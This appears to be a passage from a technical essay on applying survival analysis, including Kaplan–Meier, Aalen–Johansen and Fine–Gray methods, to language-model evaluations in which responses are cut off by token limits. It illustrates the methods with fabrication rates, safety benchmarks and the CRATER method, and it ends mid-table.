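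The calculation starts with a guess, say 50% for each half, and divides the uncertain response accordingly. That puts 2.5 of the four responses in the first half, or 62.5%. Dividing the uncertain response again in the new proportions gives 65.6%, and further rounds converge to two-thirds. The estimator does not show where within a block the onsets fall. Its basic form also handles only one kind of event, so data with clean natural ends need a version that allows for competing events.

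### Judges and unfinished text

A judge may mistake a truncated response for an evasive one, for example when the length limit cuts off a closing admission that search was unavailable. Evaluators should therefore tell the judge when a limit stopped the text and allow it to answer "not yet determined". They can measure the remaining error by taking complete responses that people have rated as honest, cutting them at the study's length limit and counting how many the judge labels evasive.

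The judge's input may also be cut. Suppose a response ends naturally at token 5,000, but the software passes only the first 2,000 tokens to the judge, which finds nothing wrong. The log records `end_turn`, but the response is censored at token 2,000 because the judge never read the rest. The record therefore needs to include the number of tokens the judge read. It also needs to include the judge's own stop reason, because a judge that reasons at length can reach its token limit before giving a verdict.

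In tests of whether models comply with harmful requests, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that the number of tokens generated could change measured success rates by up to 30% when the scoring relied on matching keywords. Such scoring commonly counts a response as compliant unless it contains a stock phrase such as "I cannot". Extending a response can therefore only turn an apparent success into a failure, since a phrase that has appeared stays in the text. Earlier papers had used different lengths, which Mazeika and colleagues said made comparisons between them "effectively meaningless".

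They fixed the length at 512 tokens and trained a language model to classify the responses instead of matching keywords. They also tested classifiers on awkward cases, including responses that open with a refusal and then do what the user asked. Under their rules, a test case succeeds if the model clearly tries to carry out the request, even badly. Such an attempt is often visible early, so 512 tokens may be enough to detect it, but the same limit would have cut off the false award at token 640.

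Researchers did not settle on a common standard. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that some fix the number of tokens the model writes and others fix the number the judge reads. The paper argues for judging the full response up to its natural end, because this most closely matches ordinary use. It also compares two popular judges on more than five million responses and finds biases of up to 24% between models, so a longer response does not by itself make the label reliable. For any new method, it advises having people check perhaps 100 of the judge's decisions.

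Limits still vary widely. In 2026, *CARE-Bench* capped outputs at 300 tokens. Tests of ability have drawn more attention to the problem. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that AISI ran seven benchmarks with different computing budgets and found that fixed caps understate what agents can do. This result does not show whether longer runs are more or less honest.

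### When missing answers count as unsafe ones

In *MANAGERBENCH*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) gave models 2,440 management decisions with two options each. In 1,428 of them, one option served the business goal but harmed people, and the other was harmless but worse for business. In the other 1,012, the control set, only low-value objects such as furniture were at risk, and the sensible choice was to pursue the goal. The models had to give their choice after the words "My answer is". Simhi and colleagues counted any response without a clear choice as wrong, reasoning that a safe option was always available.

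This hardly mattered for seven of the eight model configurations, which failed to choose in under 5% of cases. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with its hidden reasoning limited to 128 tokens, which gave no usable choice in 44.51% of cases. Few of these look like refusals, since a search for phrases such as "cannot choose" found none in its responses. Simhi and colleagues suspect the limit on reasoning. The model may have moved its reasoning into the visible answer and run out of room, as most models in the study had a limit of 1,024 tokens. In the paper's examples, a response with limited reasoning reaches "My answer is A" only after a long analysis, while one without the limit opens with those words. The stop reasons would show whether the model ran out of room.

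Counting the missing answers as wrong lowered both of the model's scores. The table shows the scores recalculated from only the usable choices, assuming that the model failed to choose at the same rate in both sets.

| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Bounded reasoning | Unbounded reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless choices, all cases | 34.3% | 56.0% |
| Harmless choices, usable answers only | 61.8% | 56.1% |
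| Goal-serving choices in the control set, all cases | 48.4% | 84.6% |
| Goal-serving choices in the control set, usable answers only | 87.3% | 84.7% |

The bounded version goes from much worse on both measures to slightly better. If the missing answers were split unevenly between the two sets, the 61.8% could be lower, but the published scores imply it is at least about 57%.

Leaving out the missing answers is no more justified than counting them as failures. With equal rates of missing answers, the bounded model's share of harmless choices could be anywhere from 34.3% (if every missing choice would have been harmful) to 78.8% (if every one would have been harmless), a range that includes the unbounded model's 56.0%. Simhi and colleagues advise caution with the bounded results, but they also cite the gap between the two versions as a sign that deeper reasoning can help models with such dilemmas.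 The gap may reflect only how often each version finished its answer.

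## Estimating time to the behaviour with Kaplan–Meier

Once an evaluator has recorded where and why each response stopped, they can use the Kaplan–Meier estimator to estimate a survival function from those records. The simplest case is when the event is completion, so *T* is the token at which a response ends naturally, and there are no competing events. Fabrication needs a modified estimator because a natural end is a competing event.

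Suppose a model's prompt and response share a window of 1,300 tokens, so a longer prompt leaves less room for the response. Of eight responses, four finish, at tokens 80, 310, 540 and 920. The window cuts off the other four at tokens 100, 270, 700 and 1,210. The lengths come from an example by Kaplan and Meier, with each month of an item's life converted to 100 tokens.

What share of responses would run past token 600 if nothing cut them off? Counting cannot answer this, because two responses were cut off before token 300 and might have ended anywhere after that. But a response that runs past token 600 must first get past token 80, then past 310, then past 540. The chance of doing all of this is a product of conditional chances:

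Pr(*T* > 600) = Pr(*T* > 80) × Pr(*T* > 310 | *T* > 80) × Pr(*T* > 540 | *T* > 310) × Pr(*T* > 600 | *T* > 540).

We can estimate each factor from the responses in the risk set at that point. All eight are in the set at token 80 and one finishes, so the first factor is 7/8. By token 310, that response and two cut-off ones have left the set. One of the remaining five finishes there, so the next factor is 4/5. The last factor is 1 because no response finishes between tokens 540 and 600.

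| Token | In the risk set | Finish there | Share that continue | Estimated survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 310 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.700 |
| 540 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.525 |
| 920 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.263 |

So an estimated 52.5% of responses run past token 600. In general, if *d*ⱼ responses have the event at position *t*ⱼ and *n*ⱼ are in the risk set there, the estimate of *S*(*t*) is the product of (1 − *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ) over all event positions up to *t*. If one response finishes at the same token where another is cut off, the finish counts as coming first.

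Simpler methods give quite different answers. If we drop the cut-off responses, three of the remaining four finish by token 600, or 75%. If we treat each cut-off as a natural end, the figure is five of eight, or 62.5%. The lecture notes *Ignoring Censoring* explain that the second method correctly estimates how long responses last before they either finish or get cut off. That length depends on the window as well as the model.

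Tichy (2026), in *The Kaplan-Meier Estimator as a Sum over Units*, shows that the product fills in the missing part of each cut-off response using the responses that were still going. By this estimate, 40% of the responses that lasted past token 270 finish by token 600 (1 − 4/5 × 3/4). The two responses cut off at tokens 100 and 270 therefore count as 0.4 of a finish each. Adding the three finishes the evaluator saw gives 3.8 out of 8, which is 47.5% again.

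About a fifth of that estimate is therefore imputed, and the share can be much higher without visibly changing the curve. If we added 20 responses that were all cut off before token 80, the survival column would stay the same, but more than three-quarters of the 47.5% would be imputed. Tichy calls this share the imputation fraction. It is worth publishing next to the curve because it shows how much of the result depends on the assumption of independent censoring.

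### Nagpal's test on chat data

*Estimation of Language Model Generation Length* (Nagpal, 2025) compares the same three methods, first on an example of eight responses. The prompt and response share a 512-token window, and three of the eight responses finish. Each method estimates the share of responses that would finish within 256 tokens. Dropping the cut-off responses gives 1.0, because all three finished ones are that short. Counting the cut-off responses as complete gives 0.875. Kaplan–Meier gives 0.453, which follows if the three responses finish when eight, six and four responses are in the risk set (1 − 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4).

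The illustration has no true answer to compare these with, so Nagpal also ran a simulation using a dataset of conversations between people and a chatbot. Nagpal treated the last reply in each conversation as the response and everything before it as the prompt. After excluding prompts longer than 512 tokens, Nagpal simulated a 512-token window shared by the prompt and response. For example, a reply to a 400-token prompt was censored at token 112 if it was longer than that. Because the dataset contains the full replies, Nagpal could also report the true share that finish within 256 tokens, which is 0.491.

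| Method | Training split | Test split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drop cut-off responses | 0.601 | 0.653 |
| Count them as complete | 0.527 | 0.598 |
| Kaplan–Meier | 0.480 | 0.466 |
| True value | 0.491 | 0.491 |

Kaplan–Meier is closest on both splits, with errors of about 1 and 2.5 percentage points. Dropping the cut-off responses gives errors of 11 and 16 points. The true value is the same for both splits, even though they contain different conversations, which suggests that Nagpal calculated it once and used it for both. If so, the errors on the test split are only approximate, but a shift of a few points would not change the ranking.

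### Whether long prompts get long answers

In Nagpal's simulation, the prompt's length alone determines where a reply is cut off. Independent censoring therefore requires prompt length to be independent of reply length, which Nagpal assumes but does not test.

The evidence from real traffic is mixed. *Enabling Efficient Batch Serving for LMaaS via Generation Length Prediction* (2024) found correlations above 0.8 between input and output length for most of the applications it studied. One example is a request to fix bugs in code and return the result, where a long input needs a long output. *ServeGen* (2025) found only a weak positive correlation in production traffic, perhaps because many requests use templates or ask for output in a fixed structure.

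*FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.48 billion requests and found that the relationship between prompt length and response length can change direction. For conventional models with under 10 billion parameters, the median response grew until prompts reached about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens, then fell by more than 60% for the longest prompts. For large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, the median response grew to about four times its starting length and then levelled off. In conversational tasks, which are the closest match to Nagpal's data, response length hardly changed with prompt length.

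That may be why the simulation worked so well. In both of its errors, though, Kaplan–Meier underestimates the share of replies under 256 tokens. This would happen if longer conversations tended to get shorter replies, because the replies still in the risk set at token 200 would mostly answer short prompts and would run longer than the cut-off replies would have. The errors are small enough that chance could also reasonably explain them.

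The error could be much larger in the bug-fixing case. Suppose 100 short prompts each leave room for 400 tokens, and 100 long prompts full of code each leave room for only 100. By token 100, 50 responses to the short prompts and 10 to the long ones have finished. The window then cuts off the other 90 responses to long prompts. Half of the 50 remaining responses finish by token 200, so the estimated survival falls from 70% to 35%, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share finished by then is 65%. If only 10 more of the responses to long prompts would have finished by token 200 without the cutoff, the true share is 47.5%.

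To check for this, Kaplan and Meier suggested grouping cases by their limits, estimating a curve for each group and comparing the curves. The limit must be known for every case, including those that had the event, so here the check requires the prompt lengths. In this example, 50% of one group and 10% of the other have finished by token 100, before any response has been cut off. Kaplan and Meier also point out that dependence can never be detected from the observed pairs alone, because a model with independent censoring can always reproduce them.

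### When every response has the same limit

Most evaluations apply one limit to everything, and Kaplan–Meier then adds nothing. Suppose *n* responses all have the limit *L*, and nothing else cuts any of them off. Before *L*, a response can leave the risk set only by having the event. The number at risk at each event position is therefore the number at risk at the previous one minus the events there:

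*n*ⱼ₊₁ = *n*ⱼ − *d*ⱼ.

Each factor in the product, (*n*ⱼ − *d*ⱼ)/*n*ⱼ, is then equal to *n*ⱼ₊₁/*n*ⱼ. When we multiply the factors, every numerator cancels with the next denominator:

*n*₂/*n*₁ × *n*₃/*n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ₊₁/*n*ₖ = *n*ₖ₊₁/*n*₁.

Here *k* is the number of event positions up to *t*. The last fraction has denominator *n*, and its numerator is the number of responses that have not had the event by *t*. The estimate is therefore a proportion that can be found by counting.

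The risk set is empty beyond *L*. If 60 of 100 responses finish within a 1,000-token limit, the share that would finish by token 2,000 could be anything from 60% to 100%. The estimator cannot narrow that range, even with more responses, unless some of them have a longer limit. Jiang and colleagues gave all their responses the same cap, so their model covers only the tokens up to it. Survival analysis lets them predict results for new questions at any budget below the cap.

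Kaplan–Meier becomes useful when the cut-off points vary. They vary with shared context windows and timeouts, and when an evaluator assigns limits at random or pools tests with different limits. An example from Kaplan and Meier fits the case of pooled tests if we read years as thousands of tokens. One test has 100 responses with a limit of 2,000 tokens, of which 70 finish in the first thousand tokens and 15 in the second thousand. Another test has 1,000 responses with a limit of 1,000 tokens, and 750 finish.

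The pooled survival at token 1,000 is 280/1,100, or 25.5%. Only the first test has data beyond that point, and half of its 30 remaining responses finish by token 2,000. The estimated survival at token 2,000 is therefore 12.7%. The first test alone gives 15%, with a standard error of 3.6 points, and pooling reduces the standard error to 2.4 points. But dropping the 250 responses that were cut off at token 1,000 would leave 15 unfinished out of 850, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call absurd.

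### How uncertain the curve is

The usual standard error comes from a formula that Major Greenwood derived in 1926 in a study of cancer. Each factor in the product is a simple proportion. The variance of a proportion, divided by its square, is about *d*ⱼ/(*n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − *d*ⱼ)). For a product, these relative variances approximately add up, so

Var(*S*(*t*)) ≈ *S*(*t*)² × the sum of *d*ⱼ/(*n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − *d*ⱼ)) over event positions up to *t*.

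At token 600 in the first example, the variance is 0.525² × (1/56 + 1/20 + 1/12), or 0.042, and the standard error is its square root, about 0.20. Eight complete responses would have given a slightly smaller standard error. Kaplan and Meier express this loss of precision as an effective sample size, which here is six. The formula also gives a standard error of about 0.20 for Nagpal's eight-response illustration, so the 0.453 is a very rough figure.

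Greenwood's formula assumes that responses are independent, but evaluators often sample the same prompt many times, and responses to the same prompt tend to have similar lengths. In the extreme case where all ten responses to each prompt are identical, 1,000 responses to 100 prompts contain only as much information as 100 responses, and the true standard error is about 3.2 times the formula's estimate.

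The standard remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The evaluator draws prompts at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set, keeps every response to each prompt drawn, and recalculates the curve. After perhaps a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results at each position form a confidence interval. Jiang and colleagues resampled questions this way, keeping together all ten responses from each of their ten model configurations.

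*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) shows how much the choice can matter. It resampled 20 items, which is a small number even though each had 84 responses. For one effect on compliance with harmful requests, the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.025 and the bootstrap gave 0.18. The effect kept the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples, but harmful compliance hardly varied in a few of them, which made the standard errors unstable.

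The bootstrap can also give confidence intervals that are too narrow when there are few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns of this for benchmarks that draw their problems from only two to ten sources. If 200 biography prompts all come from five lists of scientists, the lists may be the real clusters, and no resampling method can make up for having only five.

It is better to put all the responses into one calculation, and use the prompts only for resampling, than to calculate a separate curve for each prompt and average them. Kaplan and Meier advise against averaging curves from very small samples because the result tends to be biased. With one response per prompt, a curve has no value after its response is cut off, so the average at any later position leaves that response out, which repeats the error of dropping cut-off responses.

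### Tails, medians and means

The right-hand end of a Kaplan–Meier curve is its least reliable part, though readers often focus on it most. In the first example, only two responses are still in the risk set at token 920, so the estimated survival halves when one of them finishes. The curve then stays flat to token 1,210 because the one remaining response was cut off before it finished. A reader could easily take this to mean that responses of this length rarely end. If that last response had finished, the curve would have dropped to zero, implying that no response is ever longer.

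Printing the size of the risk set under the curve at regular positions makes this visible. *Which test for crossing survival curves?* (Dormuth, Liu and colleagues, 2022) found that 28% of the cancer trials with published survival curves omitted these numbers. An evaluator could also end the plot where the risk set falls below a number chosen in advance, such as 20 prompts.

The median is the first position where estimated survival is 0.5 or less. In the example it is token 920, but this depends on a single response. If the window had cut that response off before the event, the curve would have stayed at 0.525, and the evaluator could have reported only that the estimated median lies beyond the data. This is common when fewer than half of the responses have the event before the limit, so the median is of little use for a rare behaviour.

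The ordinary mean is worse because it depends on the whole tail. Kaplan and Meier completed their example in two ways. Following the last item until it failed gave a mean of 7.76 months, and treating it as having failed when observation stopped gave 7.18. At 100 tokens per month, the means are 776 and 718 tokens, and the difference comes entirely from one response.

The restricted mean survival time avoids the tail by stopping at a chosen position. It is the average of *T* with every value above that position counted as equal to it, and it equals the area under the survival curve up to there. For the first 1,000 tokens of the example, the area is

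80 × 1 + 230 × 0.875 + 230 × 0.7 + 380 × 0.525 + 80 × 0.2625 ≈ 663.

A model with a 1,000-token limit on every response would write about 663 tokens on average, with a standard error of about 133, which is useful for estimating costs. Kaplan and Meier recommend also giving the survival at the chosen position, here 26%, to show what share of responses were still going. In *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Klinglmüller, Fellinger and colleagues (2025) suggest fixing this position before seeing the data when a trial is meant to confirm a result. They also warn that the usual confidence intervals may fail when the risk set is small at the position that matters, especially for medians and for survival at a single point.

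### Comparing two models

The log-rank test is the most common test of whether two survival curves differ. At each position where an event occurs, it compares the number of events in one group with the number expected if both groups had the same hazard. Suppose 60 responses from model A and 40 from model B are still being written at some token, and five finish there. If the hazards were equal, we would expect three of the five to come from A. If four do, the difference is +1. The test adds these differences over all positions and divides the total by its standard deviation. A result above about 2 or below about -2 would be unusual if the curves were the same.

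The test works best when one group's hazard is a constant multiple of the other's. If the hazards cross, it can miss even a large difference because positive and negative differences cancel. Suppose model A gives either one-line answers or very long ones, and model B always gives answers of medium length. A has more finishes than expected at first and fewer later, so the differences may sum to nearly zero even though the models' answer lengths are distributed very differently.

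Dormuth and colleagues reanalysed 18 cancer trials with crossing curves. The log-rank test found no significant difference in any of them, but in nine trials at least one of ten other tests did. This comparison exaggerates the log-rank test's weakness, because they had selected 15 of the trials partly for their non-significant log-rank results, and running ten tests on each trial makes a false positive more likely. Still, one test designed to detect several patterns of difference was significant in eight of the 18 trials, far more than chance would produce.

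The log-rank test can give a significant result even when survival curves cross. Klinglmüller and colleagues examined a trial of the cancer drug nivolumab in which survival was at first worse with the drug than with chemotherapy, but better after about five months. The log-rank test showed a significant difference, but the estimated effect depended on the time period and measure used. Restricted mean survival time was 0.18 months longer with chemotherapy over the first six months and 0.41 months longer with nivolumab over the first twelve, but neither difference was significant. Survival at twelve months was significantly higher with nivolumab, by 12 percentage points.

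Some tests give more weight to early or late events and can detect differences that the log-rank test misses. In simulations by Klinglmüller and colleagues, these tests were usually more powerful than comparisons of restricted means. But a significant result may show only that the hazards differ at some point, and the group it favours can have worse survival throughout. Restricted means are easier to interpret, although two very different curves can have the same restricted mean.

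When comparing two language models, an evaluator will usually learn more from the difference in survival at one or two positions chosen in advance, such as the product's length limit, than from a single test of the whole curve, such as the log-rank test. The basic log-rank test also treats all responses as independent. If both models answered the same prompts, the evaluator can resample the prompts, keeping both models' responses to each one, and recalculate the difference each time. The resulting interval accounts for repeated samples of the same prompt and for prompts that draw long answers from both models.

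## Estimating how many responses ever show the behaviour

A biography that finished without a fabrication can't gain one later, so it is not censored. Kaplan–Meier still treats it like a truncated one, because the method has one code for the event and one for everything else.

Medical studies have the same problem. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat et al., 2004) describes two patients from a registry of Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disorder that can lead to blood cancer. One was alive without the cancer at 509 months, and the other died without it at 522 months. A Kaplan–Meier analysis treats both as censored, although only the living patient could still develop the cancer.

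### One hundred responses with three limits

Suppose an evaluator collects 100 biographies, each of a different scientist, and randomly assigns each response a limit of 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 tokens. Because the limits are random, independent censoring holds. The table shows what came first in each response. A clean ending is a natural end with no fabrication before it.

| Tokens | In the risk set at the start | Begin to fabricate | End cleanly | Hit their limit |
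| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 60 | 12 | 18 | 10 |
| 2,001 to 3,000 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Twenty-seven responses contain a fabrication, 43 end without one, and 30 had none when they hit their token limit. We want to know the share that would have contained a fabrication by token 3,000 if every response had been allowed to run that far.

If we ignore the limits, a response can leave the risk set by fabricating or by ending cleanly. Each exit has its own cause-specific hazard. For a response in the risk set at position *t*, let *h*_F(*t*) be the chance that fabrication begins there and *h*_E(*t*) the chance that the response ends cleanly there. If we treat each block of 1,000 tokens as one position to keep the arithmetic short, *h*_F is 10/100, 12/60 and 5/20 in the three blocks, and *h*_E is 20/100, 18/60 and 5/20.

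As before, *G*(*t*) is the probability that a response is in the risk set at *t*, now supposing that no limit interferes. It starts at 1 and shrinks through both exits:

*G*(*t* + 1) = *G*(*t*) × (1 − *h*_F(*t*) − *h*_E(*t*)).

The cumulative incidence of fabrication is the sum of *G*(*t*)*h*_F(*t*) over positions. If we estimate both hazards from the observed counts, we get the Aalen–Johansen estimator:

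Pr(*T* ≤ *t*) ≈ the sum of *G*(*t*ⱼ) × *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ over event positions up to *t*.

Here *d*ⱼ is the number of responses that begin to fabricate at *t*ⱼ, and *n*ⱼ is the number in the risk set at that point. Satagopan and colleagues first compute a Kaplan–Meier curve for leaving by either exit, which gives *G*, then multiply it by the hazard of the event of interest and sum the products.

| Tokens | *G* at the start | Fabricate | End cleanly | Still going |
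| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 × 10/100 = 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 × 12/60 = 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| 2,001 to 3,000 | 0.35 | 0.35 × 5/20 = 0.0875 | 0.0875 | 0.175 |

By token 3,000, an estimated 32.75% of responses contain a fabrication, 49.75% have ended without one, and 17.5% are unfinished and contain none so far.

Like Kaplan–Meier, the estimator uses the responses that continued to estimate what the cut-off ones would have done. Of the 10 responses cut off at token 1,000, it counts two as fabricating in the next block, three as ending cleanly and five as continuing. Those five and the 10 cut off at token 2,000 add 3.75 fabrications in the last block. Of the estimated 32.75 fabrications per hundred responses, 27 were observed and 5.75 are imputed. The standard error is about 5.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 if no response had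 been cut off before token 3,000.

When every response has the same limit, the estimator reduces to counting, as Kaplan–Meier does. *G*(*t*ⱼ) is then *n*ⱼ/*n*, where *n* is the number of responses at the start, so each term in the sum is *d*ⱼ/*n*.

### The general estimator

*An Empirical Transition Matrix for Non-homogeneous Markov Chains Based on Censored Observations* (Aalen and Johansen, 1978) solves a more general problem, in which a case can move between any finite number of states. Aalen had proposed the version with a single starting state in 1973. Fleming independently derived the general estimator, but only for uncensored data.

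Their method puts the estimated chances of moving between states at each position in a matrix, then multiplies the matrices in order. In our example the states are "still writing", "has fabricated" and "ended cleanly". The row for "still writing" is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) in the first block, and responses never leave the other two states. Multiplying the three blocks' matrices gives a top row of (0.175, 0.3275, 0.4975), the same answer as before. If there is only one way to leave the starting state, the method reduces to the Kaplan–Meier estimator.

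The matrix version is useful when a behaviour can be reversed. An evaluator could add a state for "stated, then corrected", or let a response move from refusing to complying, and estimate the share of responses in each state at every position. This method assumes that the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current state and position. That assumption could fail if a language model usually corrects a fabrication within a sentence or not at all.

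Aalen and Johansen also allowed a wider range of censoring than Kaplan and Meier did. The decision to stop observing may depend on past moves between states and on random events outside the process. An evaluator could therefore stop the whole study at the twentieth fabrication. This allowance does not cover a filter that cuts off responses for a dubious tone, since tone is not one of the recorded states and may well predict the next move.

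### What the common shortcuts measure

The same hundred responses can produce five quite different fabrication rates.

| Treatment of the data | Result | What it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count cut-off responses as clean | 27% | How often users would see a fabrication in a product with the same mix of limits |
| Drop cut-off responses | 38.6% | How common fabrication was among responses that reached an outcome |
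| Count cut-off responses as fabrications | 57% | How high the eventual rate could be in these 100 responses |
| One minus Kaplan–Meier, clean endings censored | 46% | How common fabrication would be by token 3,000 if responses never ended cleanly |
| Aalen–Johansen | 32.75% | How common fabrication would be by token 3,000 with no earlier cut-offs |

The 27% is the delivered rate when limits are assigned at random, which few products do. For a product with one fixed limit, the Aalen–Johansen curve directly gives the delivered rate, which is 10% at 1,000 tokens, 24% at 2,000 and 32.75% at 3,000. The eventual rate for these responses must be between 27% and 57%.

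Dropping the cut-off responses leaves 27 fabrications among 70 responses. This rate would change if the evaluator assigned the same three limits in different proportions, so it is unlikely to be useful for any decision.

The 46% is the most tempting mistake because it comes from Kaplan–Meier, a respectable method. The hazards of fabrication are 10%, 20% and 25%, so the estimated survival is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.54, which leaves 46% fabricating. Each factor correctly estimates the chance that a response entering a block gets through it without fabricating. But multiplying the factors assumes that every response enters every block unless it fabricates first. In effect, Kaplan–Meier assigns 13.25 of its 46 fabrications to responses that had already finished without fabricating.

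The error becomes obvious if we use the same method for clean endings and treat fabrications as censored. Survival is then 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.42, so 58% of responses appear to end cleanly by token 3,000. Adding the 46% that appear to fabricate gives 104%.

Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, show the size of the error in 16,237 patients admitted to hospital with heart failure. They followed every patient for five years, so the cumulative incidence of cardiovascular death is simply the proportion who died of it, which was 5,970 patients, or 36.8%. Treating the 4,245 deaths from other causes as censored gives 43.0%. This method overstates the risk even if the two kinds of death are independent, because it estimates what the risk would be if nobody died of other causes.

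Austin and colleagues advise choosing the method carefully once competing events affect more than 10% of cases. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* mentions another threshold, where competing events are at least as common as the event of interest. The invented data meet both thresholds, with 43 clean endings and 27 fabrications. Most honesty tests probably would too, since models usually finish their answers.

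The Aalen–Johansen estimate leaves 17.5% of responses unfinished at token 3,000, so the eventual rate lies between 32.75% and 50.25%, apart from sampling error. None of the five figures is that eventual rate. Narrowing the range requires either making an assumption about later tokens or letting some of the cut-off responses continue.

### Regression on the hazard or on the cumulative incidence

An evaluator may also want to know what makes fabrication more likely, such as an obscure subject or a particular instruction. Cause-specific regression estimates how a feature changes the hazard of fabrication among responses in the risk set. To fit it, the evaluator can treat clean endings as censored, because a response that has ended provides no information about the hazard at later positions. The error in the 46% came from converting the hazard of fabrication into a probability while ignoring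 the hazard of a clean ending. Fine–Gray regression, introduced in 1999, instead estimates how a feature changes the cumulative incidence.

Cause-specific regression and cumulative incidence can give different answers. Suppose an instruction to be brief doubles the hazard of ending cleanly in each block but leaves the hazard of fabrication unchanged. Cause-specific regression correctly shows no effect on the hazard of fabrication, yet the cumulative incidence by token 3,000 falls from 32.75% to 22.5%, because fewer responses last long enough to fabricate. One minus Kaplan–Meier would be 46% with or without the instruction.

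Fine–Gray regression captures the fall by keeping cleanly finished responses in its risk set. *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* (Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen, 2020) explains why this works even though those responses can no longer fabricate. The Fine–Gray hazard is the cause-specific hazard multiplied by the share of the risk set that could still fabricate. At the start of the third block of the original example, 35% of responses are still going and 41% have ended cleanly, so that share is 0.35/0.76, or 46%. The cause-specific hazard of 25% therefore becomes a Fine–Gray hazard of 11.5%. Multiplying together one minus the Fine–Gray hazard for each of the three blocks gives 67.25%, which is exactly the share of responses without a fabrication.

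Putter and colleagues also show that a feature usually cannot have a constant proportional effect on both the cause-specific hazard and the Fine–Gray hazard. The brevity instruction leaves the cause-specific hazard unchanged in every block, but it multiplies the Fine–Gray hazard by 1, then 0.71, then 0.27. A single Fine–Gray ratio would average over those values.

In the heart failure data, a history of cancer had almost no association with the rate of cardiac death among living patients, with a hazard ratio of 0.96. The Fine–Gray ratio was lower, at 0.82, because cancer raised the hazard of other deaths by 85%, leaving fewer patients to die of heart disease. Austin and colleagues recommend cause-specific models for studying causes and Fine–Gray models for predicting risk, and advise reporting both for all event types. For language models, an engineer trying to reduce fabrication needs the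 cause-specific result, while a company estimating what users will see needs the cumulative incidence.

### CRATER and three possible outcomes

Jiang and colleagues applied competing events to language models in a method called CRATER (Competing Risks Analysis of Token Expenditure in Reasoning). For any token budget, it estimates the probability that a response has finished correctly, finished incorrectly or not finished. They tested it on 2,787 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Each of ten model configurations answered every question ten times, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response. Of the 278,700 responses, 3.4% hit the limit.

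CRATER estimates the hazards by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the hazards that make the observed responses most probable. Let *h*₁ and *h*₂ be the hazards of finishing correctly and incorrectly, and let *S* be the probability of still being unfinished. Each response contributes one factor to the likelihood:

- *S*(*t*) × *h*₁(*t*) if it finished correctly at token *t*
- *S*(*t*) × *h*₂(*t*) if it finished incorrectly at token *t*
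- *S*(4,096) if it hit the limit

For the prime-factor question described earlier, the correct response contributes *S*(1,478)*h*₁(1,478) to the likelihood, the incorrect one contributes *S*(3,032)*h*₂(3,032), and the unfinished one contributes *S*(4,096). The unfinished response's term records only that neither ending had happened by the limit, so we don't have to guess which would have come. If we let the hazards take any value at each token, maximizing this kind of likelihood gives the ratios *d*ⱼ/*n*ⱼ, and so the Aalen–Johansen estimator.

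Simple ratios cannot predict how a model will do on a new question, so Jiang and colleagues modeled the logarithm of each hazard as the sum of three parts. The first depends on the question, which the method summarizes in ten numbers learned from subject and difficulty labels. The second is a time trend common to all models. The third is an adjustment for each model and type of ending, represented by a line whose slope can change at 18 token positions.

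The hazard of finishing correctly peaked early in every configuration, but the hazard of finishing incorrectly varied. The incorrect hazard peaked later than the correct one in the two Qwen2.5 models and stayed high at long lengths in the two Qwen3 models. In these four models and Gemma4 31B, it eventually overtook the correct hazard. For a typical question, a response that finishes after that point is more likely to be wrong than right. The remaining Qwen and the Gemma4 26B models kept a low incorrect hazard throughout.

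This does not mean that writing more makes a model wrong, because hard questions take longer and so make up more of the risk set at later tokens. Ten numbers per question can adjust for only part of that difference. The same caution would apply if the hazard of fabrication rose with length.

### How much the token position helps prediction

Jiang and colleagues fitted CRATER on 1,400 questions and tested it on the other 1,387. Their score, where lower is better, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of each ending and what happened, over every budget up to 4,096 tokens.

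| Version of the model | Score on new questions |
| --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.0910 |
| Without token effects | 0.0939 |
| Without question effects | 0.0973 |
| Without either | 0.0996 |

Knowing the question helps more than knowing how the hazards change with length. Removing the token effects makes each hazard constant over the whole response and worsens the score by only about 3%.

Despite that small difference, the version with constant hazards is much less accurate at short lengths. By token 128, 0.14% of responses had finished correctly, averaged over the ten configurations. The full model predicted 1.1%, and the constant-hazard version predicted 15.8%. At 4,096 tokens, the observed rate was 87.3%, while the full model predicted 87.1% and the constant-hazard version 88.3%. A constant hazard may be good enough for predicting results at the limit used in the test, but it is a poor way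 to estimate results at a much shorter limit.

At the full limit, CRATER's average predictions for correct answers were close to the truth, but it underestimated incorrect answers and overestimated unfinished ones. This weakness matters more when measuring honesty than in mathematics. A company paying for correct answers might not care whether the other answers were incorrect or unfinished, but if the incorrect answers were fabrications, CRATER would underestimate fabrication.

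### How unfinished responses change rankings

The weaker models in the study failed mostly by giving wrong answers, while most of the stronger ones failed more often by running out of tokens. The table shows seven of the ten configurations on the 1,387 test questions, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Unfinished | Correct among finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
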